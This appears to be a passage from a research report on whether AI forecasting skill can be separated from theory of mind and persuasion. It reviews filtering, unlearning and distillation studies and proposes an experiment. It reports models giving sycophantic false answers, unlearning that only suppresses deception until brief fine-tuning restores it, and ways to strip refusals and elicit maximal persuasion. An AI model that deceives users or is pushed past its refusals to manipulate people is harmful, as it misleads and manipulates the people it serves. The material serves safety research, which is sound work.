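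Filtering is difficult partly because it is unclear what counts as deceptive text. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) points out that a widely used training dataset includes the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. A filter could remove those emails. But Tang (2026) argues in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* that deception is a context-dependent behavior, not a piece of knowledge. A model may answer a question correctly when asked neutrally, then agree with a user who has the answer wrong. Lying requires knowledge of the truth and the ability to write something else, and both have many honest uses.

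### Three scopes for a social filter

The narrowest social filter would remove persuasion manuals, sales training, scam scripts and the output of known influence campaigns. A forecaster would lose little accuracy, mostly on questions about election campaigns and propaganda. But Rathi and Radford cite studies in which models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were worse at recognizing it. A forecaster trained without propaganda might similarly take a government's statements at face value.

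This filter would probably not make the model much less persuasive, because editorials, product reviews, court judgments and grant applications would still teach it to argue. Users could also teach it what it had missed by fine-tuning it. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, fine-tuning only a small add-on to the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, using pairs of claims and arguments, made its messages 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive.

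A wider filter would remove text about what people believe, want or fear. A token classifier might look for verbs such as "thinks" and remove whatever follows them. Some evidence suggests that these verbs matter. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), performance on a false-belief test improved with more training text and depended strongly on whether the question contained such a verb. This shows that the wording of the question affects the answer, but it doesn't show that removing the verbs from the training text would remove the skill.

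The wider filter would harm a forecaster much more. It would cut the sentence "Officials in Delhi believe that Washington will suspend the tariff if India buys more American oil" down to "Officials in Delhi." The forecaster would learn little from diplomatic reporting, interviews, biographies or most fiction, and would have to answer questions about named leaders mainly from base rates. It might also understand text less well. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that theory of mind relies on some of the same parts of the network as pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. A forecaster needs pragmatics to see that a minister who says he has "no plans at present" to lift a tariff has not promised to keep it.

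In return, the developer would get some protection against targeted deception, but less against propaganda, because models can persuade without theory of mind, as Moore and colleagues found.

The widest filter would remove everything about human behavior, including news, history, law, economics and fiction, and leave mathematics, physical science and engineering. A model trained on what remains would probably lack most social skills, although it could still learn some persuasion from scientific papers. It wouldn't know what a parliament or a tariff is, so it couldn't understand most forecasting questions. It would be useful for the same physical questions as small models trained on one science, and could forecast economic totals only with the help of a program that reads the numbers.

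For a general forecaster, only the middle scope is worth a serious experiment, because the narrowest would withhold too little and the widest would leave the model unable to do general forecasting. The middle scope might fail too, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful capabilities that are closely tied to useful ones.

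### Leaks and gradient routing

Any of these filters would miss some text. Suppose 20 percent of a developer's 10 trillion tokens are social. A classifier that catches 99 percent of those 2 trillion would still leave 20 billion, about 15 times as much text as Luo, Sun and Love's small model needed to match experts on a neuroscience test. Models can also learn from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

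A catch rate of 99 percent is also optimistic. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Such mistakes remove little useful text when the unwanted subject is rare. But if a social filter wrongly flagged even 10 percent of the other 8 trillion tokens, the developer would lose 800 billion tokens of useful text. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more of the text the developer wants to keep.

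Gradient routing can make text that a filter misses less of a problem. The developer keeps the unwanted text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to one part of the network, then deletes that part. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent version.

1. The developer adds a small module to each layer of the network for every subject to be isolated, such as virology.
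2. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the main network and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the main network only some of the time.
3. When the model trains on general text, training updates the main network. Now and then it also switches on a random module, so that the main network learns to work with or without one.
4. After training, the developer deletes the virology module, or keeps it for trusted users only.

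Roland and colleagues used gradient routing to isolate virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in modules of an 800-million-parameter model. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject from the start. When they removed the labels from half the data, gradient routing did much better than filtering. This may be because unlabeled text on the unwanted subject mostly updates the part of the network already set aside for it, as Shilov and colleagues found in their experiments.

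This would be an advantage for social text, which is hard to label. A developer could also compare the same model's forecasts with and without the social module. But Roland and colleagues' four subjects are all specialized, and each made up only about 0.25 percent of the training text. In another experiment, they isolated topics in children's stories, such as deadlines. With the deadline module deleted, the model still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model did after 61 percent of its training. A model that had never seen the topic did slightly better, matching an ordinary model after 65 percent of its training. Children's stories use much the same language whatever their topic, and social text probably overlaps with other writing just as much.

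The method is also still experimental. Roland and colleagues tested it on models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used it in its products. Removal worked better in larger models, relative to unfiltered models of the same size, but larger models were still better at the removed subject than smaller ones. A developer would therefore have to measure each new forecaster's social skill directly rather than rely on the trend.

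### Searching the news

Most AI forecasters search the news before they answer, which can expose them to social content that was filtered out of their training data. An article about tariff negotiations quotes the officials, explains their motives and describes what each side expects the other to do. Even if the developer removed such material from the training data, the search adds it to the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtered models can use missing knowledge when it is supplied in the prompt, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists online retrieval as a limit of any safeguard applied during training.

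A filtered model's ability to use information in its prompt could help with forecasting. If the model is bad at working out what a president wants, it could rely on journalists who have already done so, much as a forecaster can rely on a market price that reflects traders' social modeling. But the same ability would also help someone manipulate a finance director by pasting in the director's emails or a handbook on persuasion. How much it would help is uncertain, because the questions in *Deep Ignorance* were easy for anyone who had read the abstract, and using a fact from a text is easier than learning a skill from it.

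A developer could filter the search results too, giving the forecaster only dates, votes, prices and other records. This would protect the restriction but remove the reporting that makes search useful for political questions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to databases of sensitive knowledge. A forecasting company that keeps its model's weights private could do the same with news about people, although its ordinary customers would get worse political forecasts.

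Forecasting practice could also restore the social skills that filtering removed, since many practice questions are about politicians. This practice may add little social skill to an unfiltered model, but a filtered model has more to regain, and Marosi and Antal's results suggest it could regain much of it from relatively little data. The developer would therefore have to test the model's social skills again afterward.

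Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned that filtering alone will not be enough as models improve. O'Brien thinks a robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous knowledge in its prompt. That goal is sensible for bioweapons, but a political forecaster has to reason about the people in the news it reads, so the same safeguard would stop it from forecasting.

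## Removing social skills from a finished model

Unlearning trains a finished model further so that it does badly on a forget set of social tasks but not on a retain set that includes forecasting. Unlike filtering training data, it doesn't require training a new model, so it takes far less compute, and a developer could apply it to the general-purpose models that today's best forecasters run on. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) lists manipulation among the dangerous skills that models can learn in pretraining. But researchers have mostly used unlearning to remove facts, not skills, and even then the effects tend not to last.

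### Training a model to forget

A language model normally learns by lowering −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the training text. The simplest kind of unlearning, gradient difference, lowers this loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. Because −ln p has no upper limit, training can keep raising it long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text, which risks damaging the model's other abilities.

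Negative preference optimization (NPO), a common baseline in recent studies, avoids this with a different loss on the forget set:

forget loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + ρ^β).

Here ρ is the probability the model now gives a forget-set text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning, and β controls how quickly the push to lower that probability weakens. With β = 1, the loss starts at 1.39, falls to 0.19 when the text is a tenth as likely as before, and approaches zero as the text becomes even less likely. The push on the text's log-probability falls to 18 percent of its starting strength when the text is a tenth as likely, and to 2 percent when it is a hundredth as likely. The developer adds the ordinary loss on the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities.

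NPO makes an answer unlikely without specifying what should replace it. Suppose the forget set contains correct answers to questions about where James thinks his keys are. He leaves them in a drawer, and his wife moves them, in some versions while he is out and in others while he watches. A model that gets nearly every version wrong must still be working out what James believes. On a two-choice test, the developer should therefore aim for 50 percent, the score from guessing, and treat a score near zero as a warning.

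### Suppression and relearning

A low score after unlearning may mean the model has lost the skill, or only that it no longer shows it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls the second case behavioral suppression. It uses "true forgetting" only for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten, and describes achieving this as an open challenge for large models. Refusals can also make unlearning look successful, so *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) counts them as failures.

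Relearning tests help tell suppression from removal. Testers fine-tune the treated model on examples of the missing skill and count how many examples or training steps it takes to bring the skill back. They do the same with a model that never had the skill. If the untaught model needs 10,000 examples to reach 80 percent accuracy and the treated model needs 100, the treated model had kept most of what it was supposed to forget. (These numbers are invented.)

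Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that a model's outputs can be misleading evidence that it has lost a skill. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and a second model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on both languages until their outputs nearly matched. The bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean, but when they fine-tuned both models on Korean text, it learned Korean much faster than the English-only model. They found the same effect in a model that had learned multiplication and division.

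Later methods have reduced this problem but not solved it. The method in *BLADE* (2026) beat seven others on one test of forgetting, but a single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set still weakened its effect. Some of the methods compared in *Less is More* (2026) slowed relearning, but none prevented it. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), this is partly because unlearning mostly changes a few dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, which fine-tuning easily restores.

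### Distilling the unlearned model

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". AI companies already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first applied unlearning to the teacher, then distilled it into a student that started from random weights. The student learned what the teacher still did and had no old weights that could retain the unwanted skill. When retrained on the removed skill, either Korean or multiplication, the student relearned it much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

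Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so the researchers also tested a compromise. They shrank the unlearned model's weights, added random noise, and used distillation to repair the damage. More noise removes more of the old skill, but the repair then takes more computing power. At its strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power and needing labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. It also made the removal of weapons-related knowledge more robust.

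Social skill is harder to separate from other text than Korean is from English, though, because it runs through ordinary writing. If the teacher's predictions still reflect what James believes whenever he appears in a story, the student will learn to track his beliefs too. So the initial unlearning has to work on all kinds of writing, not just test questions. Lee and colleagues found that a teacher that had forgotten less cleanly produced a less robust student.

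A student model may also pick up traits that are not visible in its training data. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a student fine-tuned on an unsafe teacher's advice about laboratory work, filtered to keep only the safe advice. The student answered 48.6 percent of laboratory safety questions unsafely, compared with 18.3 percent for a student with an ordinary teacher. It picked up a tendency rather than a skill, and it had started from the same weights as its teacher. The result is therefore more of a worry for the noisy copy, which keeps some of the teacher's weights, than for a student that starts from scratch.

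### The parameters behind theory of mind

The best-known attempt to disable a social skill in a finished model changed very few of its parameters. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each parameter affected answers to theory-of-mind questions. They left unchanged the parameters that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text. Of the rest, they took those that most affected the theory-of-mind answers and replaced them with an average value. This changed at most 0.003 percent of the parameters in Llama 3-8B, or about 240,000 out of 8 billion, and only about 6,000 in one 3-billion-parameter model.

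The table shows average accuracy on the stories about James and others like them. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Theory of mind before | After | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 61.7% | 49.0% | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.9% | 47.9% | 7.22 | 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9% | 43.4% | 6.85 | 8.12 |
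| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.3% | 38.1% | 7.46 | 8.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.8% | 63.4% | 7.77 | 7.67 |

Of the 14 Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, 13 lost between 6 and 23 points on theory of mind. Changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect, so the targeted parameters clearly matter. The size of the losses is less certain, because Wu and colleagues tried changing 25 different shares of each model's parameters and reported the one that hurt theory of mind most.

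The increase in perplexity was fairly large in some models, though the paper calls it marginal. Llama 3-8B's perplexity rose about four-fifths of the way to that of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Most models also became worse at repeating passages word for word, especially long ones, and lost accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Accuracy fell most on subjects such as business ethics and logical fallacies. It fell less, and sometimes rose, on global facts and high school mathematics.

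Wu and colleagues traced the damage to how these models track word positions. Jamba, which does not use the same method, was unharmed. This suggests that the change mainly made the models worse at following a text. Scores on individual story types support this interpretation. In one set of stories, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on characters with false beliefs fell only from 68.5 to 67 percent. Its accuracy on characters who had been told the truth fell from 94.5 to 69 percent, though those questions require less insight into another mind. A forecaster that had trouble following long news articles would probably do worse on every question that depended on them.

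### Shared and separate mechanisms

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have since found more precise targets. Wang and colleagues built an AI system that plans and runs interpretability experiments by itself. In one test, the system tells a model that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asks either what James believes or where the final really is. In Pythia-1B, a small language model, the system found the attention head (a component that moves information between words) that mattered most for reporting James's belief. Switching it off cut accuracy on the belief questions from 86 to 34 percent. Accuracy on the real location stayed at 71 percent, and perplexity rose only from 7.96 to 8.05.

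This is the clearest sign so far that a developer could disable belief tracking without affecting other abilities. However, the task is very easy because the prompt states what James believes, and the model only has to retrieve it. A manipulator usually has to infer what someone believes from indirect evidence.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied beliefs, including ones that a model has to infer from what a character saw. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found one mechanism that stores a value, such as the color of a cup, and another, which they call a router, that selects whose version of the facts a question is about. When they removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on stated beliefs fell from 96 percent to zero. The router for questions about reality was almost entirely separate.

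Removing the router might, however, stop a model from keeping "if the tariff ends" apart from what is true now, which it must do to make conditional forecasts. The same researchers' companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), studied smaller models and found that much the same router handles beliefs, hypotheticals, the past and the future. A control learned from one of these contexts kept 71 to 89 percent of its effect when applied to the others, on a scale where random interference scores zero. A control learned from statements about the past also changed answers about the future 81 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers did not test forecasting, and they found some differences between kinds of context within the shared mechanism, so a more precise intervention might spare hypotheticals.

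Two other studies suggest that social skills overlap with abilities a forecaster needs. In the undergraduate thesis *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) found that the same attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter model handle both a person's false belief and an outdated photograph. These heads seem to detect any mismatch between a description and the current state of the world. A forecaster needs to notice such mismatches when it reads last month's news.

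*On Emergent Social World Models* reports a broader test in 20 models. The researchers switched off up to 1 percent of each model's units, choosing those most active on theory-of-mind questions. The models got worse at theory of mind, at understanding implied meaning and, in further checks, at keeping track of objects as a story changes. Basic language tests showed no clear loss. But switching off the same number of the least relevant units did roughly three-quarters as much damage to theory of mind, so only a small part of the effect was specific to the targeted units.

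### Deception and persuasion

Tang tested unlearning on deception in two 32-billion-parameter models. Each example in the forget set paired a question with a false answer that the model gave when it was instructed to do something such as please the user. The model had answered the same question honestly when asked neutrally. Unlearning with NPO left much of the deception in place. Training the models to give their neutral answers despite such instructions worked better, but it also made them ignore harmless instructions and reveal secrets they had been asked to keep.

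A third method trained the models to acknowledge the pressure in their reasoning and then answer honestly. It cut deception from 50–67 percent of test questions to 1–2.5 percent, and the models still followed instructions and kept secrets. But ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples could restore most of the deception. A hardened version of the training held up against ten steps, but it made the models worse at using legitimate instructions.

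This method is useful for making a forecaster more honest, but it is weak evidence that developers can remove the ability to deceive. It is designed to change when a model deceives while preserving what the model knows. A model that can keep a secret from a user also retains part of what it needs to deceive.

No comparable experiment on removing persuasive skill seems to exist. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) identifies attention heads involved when persuasive text changes a model's own answer, which is different from changing a person's mind. Earlier attempts to steer a small model with an internal pattern for persuasion had little effect on how often it tried to persuade. Removing theory of mind might not help much either. Moore and colleagues found that o3 persuaded at least as well as humans in realistic experiments and less well than humans in a controlled one, even though it referred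 to people's mental states less often in the realistic experiments.

### Lists of facts and social skills

A developer can build a factual forget set by listing dangerous pathogens, collecting papers about them and writing questions with known answers. The retain set can include other biology, to check that the model still understands ordinary infections. Experts will dispute borderline papers, but they could mostly agree on what belongs in each set.

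Unlearning methods can also work on some skills. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) targeted mathematics, Python programming and comprehension of seven languages. Its better method cut performance on the chosen skill by over 80 percent and on other tasks by less than 10 percent in most cases. The method detects the internal activity that questions about the skill produce and makes the model abstain. This leaves the skill in the weights and depends on the questions being easy to recognize. Requests for Python code usually are, but it is harder to tell whether a forecasting question needs social modeling, since a question about a tariff may or may not require working out what a president wants.

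Theory of mind is hard to define, partly for philosophical reasons. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) discusses a well-known computer model of how people infer a student's beliefs and desires from the student's route past some food trucks. The program also has to represent parking spots, and it has no clear boundary between knowledge of minds and knowledge of parking. A forget set for inferring beliefs has the same problem, because "The minister has seen the poll and will probably resign" is both an inference about a mind and the kind of forecast that the developer wants to keep.

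It is also harder to test whether a model has lost a social skill than whether it has lost a fact. If a model can no longer name a pathogen under any phrasing, it has probably lost or hidden that fact, but a model that fails a story about James may have lost theory of mind, lost track of the story or lost a trick that works only on that test. Relearning tests also need a comparison model that never had the skill, and nobody seems to have trained a capable language model without social content. Testers could instead compare how quickly a model relearns theory of mind with how quickly it learns an arbitrary skill of similar difficulty, as Marosi and Antal did in chess.

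### Forecasting accuracy after removal

No published study appears to have removed a social skill from a model and then measured its forecasting accuracy. The closest work is on unlearning facts. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) deals with financial research in which a model asked to "predict" a past event may already know the outcome. Its method adjusts a large model's next-token scores by the difference between the scores of two specialized models, which suppresses the unwanted knowledge without changing the large model's weights. A developer might try the same method with social text, but the social skill would remain in the large model's weights.

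The theory-of-mind experiments show that small changes can make models much worse at questions about beliefs, but not that the loss would survive retraining. Distillation might make it last, but the evidence for that comes from experiments with Korean, arithmetic and weapons knowledge. Damage to forecasting is also only an inference, but the studies suggest looking for it first in questions that depend on long articles, conditional questions, and questions where recent news has made older reports outdated. Forecasts from base rates and numerical data would probably suffer less, since the models in Wu and colleagues' experiment kept most of their factual knowledge and mathematics.

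## A test that would show whether the capabilities separate

No published study appears to have trained a model to forecast and then tested how well it understands or persuades people. Such an experiment is feasible because researchers have already tried nearly every part of it separately. The design proposed below combines their methods.

### Training four copies of one model

Researchers would take four identical copies of an open-weight language model and train each on different material.

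| Copy | Training material | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Weather, geology and laboratory results | Will more than 60 mm of rain fall at Heathrow in March? |
| Aggregate | Totals and averages over large populations | Will US consumer prices be up at least 4.0 percent over the year? |
| Strategic | Decisions by named leaders, companies and governments | Will the Trump administration suspend its tariffs on Indian imports? |
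| Control | Mathematics and logic puzzles | How many whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? |

The aggregate material would leave out questions about how people respond to messages, since those would train persuasion directly. The first three copies would be trained with a reward based on the Brier score, and the control with a reward for correct answers. All four would get the same amount of computing power rather than the same number of questions, because a model may reason much longer about a question on tariffs than one on rain.

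The control is needed because practice at any kind of reasoning might improve theory of mind. *GlyphBench* (2026) made a similar comparison by applying one training recipe to 100 games, 100 math problems and 100 coding problems. It then tested the models on 3,100 unrelated reasoning problems, and the games helped more than math or code. The choice of control therefore matters, and researchers should also keep an untrained fifth copy. If the physical copy and the control both improved at theory of mind, forecasting would not be the cause, but a developer would still have a more socially skilled model.

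Researchers should repeat the experiment with a second model family, because *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same math training moved a Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model in opposite directions on many other tasks. They should also test several sizes (say 4, 30 and 200 billion parameters), because training may transfer more to other tasks in larger models.

### Questions and news archives

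*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides much of what the forecasting half of the test needs. Its environment replays 1,568 past events from Polymarket alongside 18.8 million dated news articles. On each date, a model can search and read only the articles available by then, run calculations and give a forecast. The outcomes are already known, so researchers can score the forecast immediately and run the same test on another model. The environment uses 1,338 events for training and 230 later ones for testing. The test events run from March to May 2026, so the base model's original training must have ended before March 2026.

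Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on the research and forecasts of a much larger one. Its Brier score, on a scale from 0 to 2, improved from 0.924 to 0.749, which is only slightly better than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every option the same probability. The method would also be wrong for this experiment, because a model that imitates a larger one's reasoning might pick up social skill from it, a problem that rewards based on outcomes avoid.

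Forecast-Dojo also has too few questions. In the trial, the 95 percent interval for the improvement was about 0.04 either way. If the 230 test events were split evenly among physical, aggregate and strategic questions, the interval for each type would be about 0.065 either way, so a modest loss could easily go undetected. Researchers could write more questions from the news archive, as Chandak and colleagues did with other articles, and generate physical questions from weather records.

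Every copy should forecast from the same set of saved articles. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded every two days what four search services returned for 150 open questions. When they repeated the searches after the questions had settled, the results nearly gave away the outcome for up to 92 percent of the questions, even with date filters. Changing the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the differences between the tested models. A second test could let each copy search for itself, because good searching is part of forecasting. Researchers may not have to write the training software for this, since *Do Your Own Research* (2026) has a training environment for forecasting by search on a hub run by the company Prime Intellect.

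Each copy would answer new questions of every type, including types absent from its training. If training on rainfall questions also improved political forecasts, a developer might not need political training questions. Researchers would have to check how much of any such gain came only from better calibration.

### Testing social skill

Theory-of-mind tests should use formats that the models have never practiced, since models easily learn tricks that work on a single test. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) is a good candidate based on real conversations. In one part, models identify what the speakers believe or want. In a harder part, they are given a description of someone's state of mind, without the conversation, and predict how the conversation would continue. Models did well on the first part and struggled with the second, though a human expert answered every question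 correctly. Forecasting practice seems more likely to improve performance on the second part, because predicting a minister's decision also requires reasoning from motives to actions.

To test strategic play, researchers could use the repeated hide-and-seek game described earlier and add a negotiation. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to infer what its counterpart wanted and predict the counterpart's next move, and the model then negotiated better. This is the closest evidence so far that better social modeling can improve how a model deals with others.

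Two tests of persuasion need no new participants. In the first, each copy predicts which of several messages worked best in past experiments. This measures r in the formula for the campaign with 100 drafts. The second, *PerSo* (2026), uses records of real people persuading one another to test how well a model understands the exchange and how well it chooses what to do.

Every copy should first get the same short training in ordinary conversation. Otherwise, a copy trained to produce probabilities might fail to persuade anyone just because it was bad at conversation. In their persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave all their open models the same 100,000 sample conversations for this purpose. The copies would then try to persuade real people, who would rate their opinions from 0 to 100, as in those experiments.

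Participants should also get the chance to sign a real petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found almost no correlation (0.05) between their effects on opinion and their effects on signing. The estimate is rough, but a second study also found no clear link. A forecaster might therefore be better at getting people to act even if it is no better at changing their minds.

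### Drawing out the skill

A model that fails to persuade may lack the skill, or it may be refusing to use it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that GPT-5.6 Terra refused to argue for a flat tax in 5 of 10 trial runs until they reworded the policy. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* started with a model that had already been altered to refuse less, but the model still rejected an instruction to be more persuasive until it was trained on conspiracy texts. In the same study, GPT-4's messages moved readers no more than a neutral text did, although GPT-4 had outperformed human persuaders in an earlier experiment.

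The testers should therefore try hard to make every copy persuasive. They could give each one the most persuasive prompts known, fine-tune it on the same persuasion data, and use a reward model to choose among its replies. Without a reward model, a test of the small Llama model that Hackenburg and colleagues studied would have missed a third of the persuasiveness a determined user could get from it.

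Too much of this training could make all the copies equally persuasive, and the test would then not show whether the capabilities separate. Researchers should therefore record how quickly each copy improves, as in a relearning test. Testing with people at every stage would be expensive, so researchers could use PerSo for the intermediate checks and have people talk only with the versions from before and after the full training effort.

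Written tests need similar care. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only how a program extracted the final answer from a model's output, and the model's score on a math test rose from 23 to 57 percent. A copy that had learned to end every answer with a probability could lose points on a theory-of-mind test just because the scoring program failed to find its answer.

### Showing that nothing changed

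If the study finds no significant difference in persuasiveness between the strategic copy and the control, forecasting training may still have changed persuasion, because a small study will often miss a real difference. For such cases, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends that researchers first state a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then test whether they can reject a true difference larger than the margin in either direction. If they can, they may treat the models as equivalent. This amounts to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero.

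Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this method in an experiment on AI persuasion. They had 1,500 British adults talk with the same chatbot and told some of them beforehand that it was an AI. The label changed the chatbot's effect by an estimated 0.06 points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.97 to 2.08. That interval fell within the 3.7-point margin they had set in advance, so they could conclude that any effect of the label was small. With a margin of 1 point, the same data would have been inconclusive.

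*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) suggests setting the margin by asking what size of effect would change a decision. For a forecaster, a useful comparison is the 1.6-point increase in persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues expect from ten times more computing power. A margin of 1 point would rule out an effect that large, but a margin of 3.7 points would not rule out even the 3.2 points they expect from a hundredfold increase.

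A 1-point margin requires a lot of people. Suppose participants' final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, close to the 24.5 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found in a pilot. For an ordinary test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two models, the number of people per model is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 9,800.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. An equivalence test with a margin of 1 point needs slightly more:

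n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × 25² / 1² ≈ 10,700.

Each of its two tests is one-sided, which lowers the first number to 1.645. But both tests must succeed, so each can have only a 10 percent chance of failing, which raises the second number to 1.28. This calculation assumes the models are equally persuasive. If one were half a point more persuasive, showing the difference was under 1 point would take nearly three times as many people.

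Adjusting for people's initial opinions would cut the number of participants needed to about 5,900 per model, if those opinions explain 45 percent of the variation in final ratings, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed. Four copies at each of three sizes would then need about 71,000 people, slightly fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. With 5,900 people per model, the study could also show that petition-signing rates were equivalent to within about 2.7 percentage points, even in the worst case, where half the participants sign.

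Training the same copy again can produce a slightly different model, which adds uncertainty that more participants can't remove. Suppose repeated training runs differ in persuasiveness by a standard deviation of half a point. If the researchers trained each copy five times and divided the same 5,900 people among the five versions, statistical power would fall from 80 percent to about 40 percent. With 20 versions, it would be about 70 percent. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), which trains models on one task and tests them on others, averages its results over 5 to 20 random seeds. That many training runs would be affordable for small models but probably not for the largest.

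The written tests need a margin too. If every copy answers the same questions, the number of questions needed depends mainly on how often one copy is right where another is wrong. Singh found that a compressed model and its original typically disagree in this way on 14 percent of MMLU questions. At that rate, by Lakens's method, showing equivalence to within 2 percentage points would take about 3,000 questions. With 600 questions, the number Sarangi and Salam used for OpenToM, the margin would have to be at least about 4.5 points. Many existing theory-of-mind results are therefore too imprecise to show that a skill stayed the same.

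### Starting from models without the skill

The second half of the experiment would measure how much forecasting depends on social skill that a model already has. Researchers would train one copy of a model to forget social tasks and then distill it into a fresh model, which makes the loss more likely to last. They would put another copy through the same procedure with an unrelated subject, such as chess, until it had lost about as much general ability, measured by how well it predicts ordinary text. Nearly any unlearning does some damage, so comparing the two models' forecasts would show how much of the harm to forecasting comes from losing social skill in particular.

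Both models would forecast physical, aggregate and strategic questions from the same saved articles. To use invented numbers, suppose removing chess worsens the Brier score by 0.003 on every type of question, while removing social skill worsens it by 0.004 on physical questions and 0.025 on strategic ones. Removing social skill would then worsen the score by 0.001 more than removing chess on physical questions, and by 0.022 more on strategic ones. The researchers would next give both models the same forecasting training and test them again to see whether the socially weakened model catches up, and whether its social skill returns as it does.

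### What the results would look like

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, assuming that the training improves forecasting in all three forecasting copies.

| Measurement | The skills separate | The skills do not separate | Mixed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scores of the physical copy | Within the margin of the control | Higher than the control | Within the margin |
| Social scores of the aggregate copy | Within the margin | Higher | Within the margin |
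| Social scores of the strategic copy | Within the margin | Higher | Higher |
| Forecasting after removal of social skill | Little extra loss on any type | Extra loss on every type | Extra loss mainly on strategic questions |

A rise in the physical copy's social scores would be the clearest evidence that the skills can't be separated, because questions about rain offer no practice at reading people. Researchers should test the copy at several points during training to see whether its social scores rise along with its forecasting. If its forecasting never improved, unchanged social scores would not show that the skills can be separated.

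The training and removal experiments could also give conflicting results. Forecasting practice might leave the model's social skill unchanged, while removing that skill made its forecasts much less accurate. The model would then be relying on what it had learned about people from ordinary text, so choosing the training questions carefully would not help a developer much. In the opposite case, practice would make the model more socially skilled, but removing the skill would reduce accuracy only slightly. A developer could then train the forecaster on anything and remove the social skill afterwards.

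A mixed result would mean that a developer could build a forecaster for weather, epidemics, economic totals and technical trends without making it better at modeling or manipulating people. The developer would need to treat forecasts about named leaders separately, either by leaving them to human experts or by building a second system and limiting who can use it. The risk from that second system would depend largely on which social scores had risen. A strategic copy that had improved at theory of mind but not at persuasion would be more useful to a con artist than to a propagandist, and some developers might accept that risk.

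Researchers could also test where the separation stops by training further copies on the decisions of parliaments with hundreds of members, committees of nine, or single leaders, and measuring which kind of training makes a model better at reading people.
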